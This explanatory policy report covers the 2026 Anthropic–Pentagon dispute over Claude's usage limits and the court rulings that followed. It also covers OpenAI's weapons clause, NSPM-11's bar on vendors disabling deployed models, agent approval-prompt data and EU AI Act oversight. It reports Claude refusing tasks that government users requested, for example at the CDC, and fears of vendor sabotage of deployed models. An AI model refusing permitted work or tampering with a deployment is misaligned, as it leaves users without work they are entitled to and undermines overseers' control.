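In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. The company also said dropping the limits would contradict its values. Better models could make the reliability argument obsolete, but not the argument from values.

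On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential.

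Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

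The formal letters arrived on 4 March. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), this was the first time an American company had been designated a supply chain risk. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had written the memorandum in which he called Anthropic a hostile party.

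### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon's case is partly about who should make military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. If that is accurate, an officer facing an urgent threat might have had to wait to reach a company executive. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

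The department also argued that Anthropic might sabotage Claude. Michael first warned that the company could alter or shut off the model during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a later version before delivering it. Fortune's *Judge* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes government lawyers as saying AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it does physical hardware.

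That argument has some merit, because testers cannot try every possible prompt. But it applies to every supplier of such models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The department and outside cloud companies also test each new version of Claude before anyone uses it in operations.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a narrower case for the Pentagon for a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Anthropic answered that the government could buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made the same point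 in court in May, and argued that Hegseth had a legal duty to look for less intrusive measures first.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different statutes, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month, Judge Lin suspended the designation under the first statute. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

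The final rulings also conflicted. In Washington, two of the three appeals court judges upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

| Issue | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply chain security law |
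| Did Anthropic pose a risk covered by the statute? | No, there was no articulable basis to expect sabotage | Yes, the department had "ample support" for thinking so |
| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one before the penalties took effect | Yes, it had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
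| Result | The judge struck the designation down | The designation stands |

The Washington majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Judge Lin had looked at one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found it much less alarming. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The Washington majority also thought that the president and the secretary should balance the competing risks, so it gave much more weight to the department's assessment than Lin had.

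The government told the appeals court in Washington that its two designations of Anthropic were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). As a result, the Washington ruling kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain despite Judge Lin's decision for Anthropic in California.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also complains in the petition that it received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive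 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A complete victory in court would protect Anthropic from punishment but would not force the military to accept its restrictions. Judge Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her order lets it lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits even though it estimated that the penalties could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. But the limits apply only to Claude, so the Pentagon could avoid them by switching suppliers.

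Agencies would find the restriction harder to avoid if every leading AI company kept it. OpenAI opposed the designation, and some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Even if all the companies kept the restriction, agencies could still adapt open-source models or develop their own, as Trump's June memorandum allows.

### What OpenAI's agreement permits

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which is that nobody may use OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language OpenAI published is looser. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", and the ban on letting it independently direct autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

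How much this clause forbids depends on whether any policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 may not require it, since senior officials can approve autonomous weapons under it. If they approved one, the department could argue that no policy required human control in that case, so OpenAI's system could direct the weapon. OpenAI's red line would forbid this, but the published clause might not.

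It is also unclear whether "Department policy" means the policy in force when the two sides signed or when someone uses the system. OpenAI maintains that the agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen it. On that reading, if a new directive in 2027 removed the requirement for appropriate human judgement, the department would still have to meet the 2023 standard when using OpenAI's models. On the other reading, Hegseth could loosen the contract by signing a new directive, without asking the company. The question became practical within about three months, when Trump ordered the directive's revision.

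Howard and Versweyveld argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) that the contract does not fix the law as it stood at signing. The contract mentions the directive of 25 January 2023 by date, but only in a sentence about testing, which they read as describing existing policy rather than promising to keep following it. They add that lawyers who want to fix the law at the date of signing use an explicit "freezing clause", and the published extract has none.

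They also cite Supreme Court cases. In 1871 a railway gave the Mottleys, an injured couple, free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the court held that the railway could no longer honour the couple's passes. In a 1996 case, savings banks had agreed with regulators to follow "all applicable statutes", and the court treated this as a duty to obey later laws too.

These cases are good evidence of what "lawful" usually means in a contract, but weaker evidence that the Pentagon could not have promised more. A customer can agree to use a product more narrowly than the law allows without stopping Congress from changing the law. Anthropic's contract named two forbidden uses, and a later directive would not have changed that wording. OpenAI's limit would probably have lasted longer if its clause had forbidden its models outright to direct autonomous weapons.

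The department can change its own policies whenever it wants, according to Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (quoted in Howard and Versweyveld). OpenAI has published only part of the contract, so another clause might settle the matter. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional language that explicitly prohibits deliberate domestic surveillance, but it announced no comparable change to the weapons clause.

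OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. The department can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so they run on remote computers rather than on the weapon itself. OpenAI runs its own filters, and its security-cleared engineers work with the department. Cloud access makes the models unsuitable for a drone that must choose targets after jamming has cut its link, but it would not stop a program at headquarters from choosing a target and sending the order to a drone. OpenAI describes its staff as "in the loop" but does not suggest that they approve each military action.

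### The bar on switching systems off

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, also limits a supplier's power over AI systems the military already uses. The White House text tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* explains that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns about how the military was using it.

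This makes military sense because a crew that relies on software to identify incoming missiles should not lose that software when its supplier has a contract dispute, a change of management or a security breach. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that dependence on single vendors had left American forces exposed.

But the bar also removes one way to enforce a human-judgement requirement. If a supplier learned that a unit was letting the model choose targets in breach of the contract, it could complain, sue or decline to renew, but it could not stop the use immediately. A court case might take months, and the supplier would have to prove what had happened on a classified system.

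The ban fits OpenAI's arrangement better than Anthropic's, which caused the dispute. According to Judge Lin, Anthropic could not disable Claude on the Pentagon's systems. OpenAI says that it retains "full discretion" over its safety software and can end the contract if the government breaks its terms. If that software blocked a military request, it might count as preventing the use of the system. It is unclear how officials would reconcile the ban with OpenAI's discretion, though they could approve the software in advance.

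NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), another law firm's briefing, takes this to cover companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower than that, since a company can ask for a limit in negotiations without having the power to disable anything. Even so, companies that saw what happened to Anthropic may decide not to ask for limits.

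### Approval prompts for AI agents

A much larger group of people now approves machine actions at work. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Many agents ask the user's permission before a step that could do damage, which puts the user in the loop. Users can often turn these requests off and either watch the agent, which puts them on the loop, or leave it to work alone.

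In early 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of their sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. It also reported that users accepted 93% of the approval prompts they received.

Users who approved 93% of requests may still have thought about each one, since most requests from a good agent should be harmless and users did refuse about one in fourteen. But we can't tell from the approval rate whether they refused the right ones. If 10 requests in 1,000 were dangerous, users could refuse 70 and still approve all 10 dangerous ones.

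Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next.) This suggests that many of them were still paying attention, but had moved from approving each step to supervising. Experience may not be the only cause, since people who found the agent unreliable may have given up early, and those who stayed may have had safer tasks for it.

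Automatic approval can save considerable time. If an agent requests approval 100 times a day and each answer takes 15 seconds, the user spends 25 minutes a day answering. Often, even more time is lost while the agent waits for a user who is in a meeting. Automatic approval removes both delays, but the user loses the chance to stop a harmful action before it happens.

How much that matters depends on whether the user can undo the action. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, so watching and correcting may be enough. Nobody can restore a deleted database that had no backup, or undo a missile strike. A sensible rule might therefore let the agent edit files freely and require approval only for irreversible steps, which would also give the user fewer requests to click through.

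Claude Code is a poor model of a targeting headquarters, because its users can choose their own settings and most of their mistakes do little harm. Yet the figures on approvals and refusals are useful because armed forces do not publish theirs. They suggest that people may give up step-by-step approval simply because it is tedious, even when no enemy is hurrying them. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a mode in which another AI model reviews many actions, so the agent needs to ask its user less often.

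### Article 14 of the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets a more demanding standard for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
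- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, and decide to ignore or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

This requirement is stricter than one that asks only for a signature, because it covers what the person must be able to understand and do. But it does not require approval of every decision or set a minimum time for review, so a manager could have a well-designed interface and a stop button and still have to approve 500 job applications in a morning. The Act separately requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

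One requirement in Article 14 is much easier to check. When a system identifies someone remotely by a physical feature such as the face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But European or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if applying it would be disproportionate, although mistakes in those fields can have especially serious consequences.

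The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and presented the change as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on business. A delay gives companies time to build their products and habits before the rules apply, even though it does not weaken the text. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

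### Ways to make the rules last

The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends that Congress add safeguards to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. A statute would be harder to undo than a directive. It would not show whether officers were following it, though other measures could help with that.

The Senate's draft bill would create a register of incidents so that units could learn from each other's problems. The main objection is that people will not report mistakes that could end their careers. Aviation authorities reduce this problem by protecting people who report honest errors, but a commander may be reluctant to do the same after civilian deaths. A public register could also show an enemy how to fool a weapon. The department could keep the details secret and publish yearly totals, but these can mislead, because a unit that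 reports honestly will look worse than one that hides its mistakes. The register would also miss hasty approvals that happened to turn out well.

Decision logs would reveal more of those if targeting software recorded timings and refusals, which are missing from the records of the current wars. But officers would learn what the log measures and could leave a file open for two minutes while doing something else, so investigators would need to compare the times with the quality of the decisions. Officers may also fear that a prosecutor will use the log against them.

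Airport security software directly tests whether screeners notice weapons by inserting fake ones into X-ray images. An army could put targets it knows are bad into a practice list and count how many its officers reject. Using a live list would be more realistic but far more dangerous, since a fake target that an officer approved might lead to a real strike. The software would have to block fake targets whatever the officer decided.

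Without outside inspection, armed forces judge their own compliance, and the Pentagon's internal arrangements look weak. Bot Mutiny cites an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to that report, the department's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI positions were filled in February 2026.

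Commanders would object that outsiders might leak secrets or slow operations. Inspectors with security clearances could review a random sample of decisions afterwards, which would not delay a strike. They could report a breach to Congress but could not switch anything off, so they would also avoid the Pentagon's main complaint about Anthropic. But they could not prevent the first harmful strike, and their reports might have little effect if Congress supported the commander.

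The government already has a model for limiting waivers. Under NSPM-11, an agency that should end a company's contract can grant an exception to keep working with the company for up to one year, and the head of the agency must personally report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, sets no time limit on a waiver of senior review for an autonomous weapon.

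A waiver with a time limit could expire in the middle of a battle, so an official would need power to extend it briefly. Waivers could also be renewed routinely, as with the Citation jets. To guard against this, Congress could require a different official to approve each renewal after reading the incident reports and decision logs. That would make renewal harder but still possible in an emergency. But if both officials answer to a secretary who wants the weapon in use, the second official's approval may add little.
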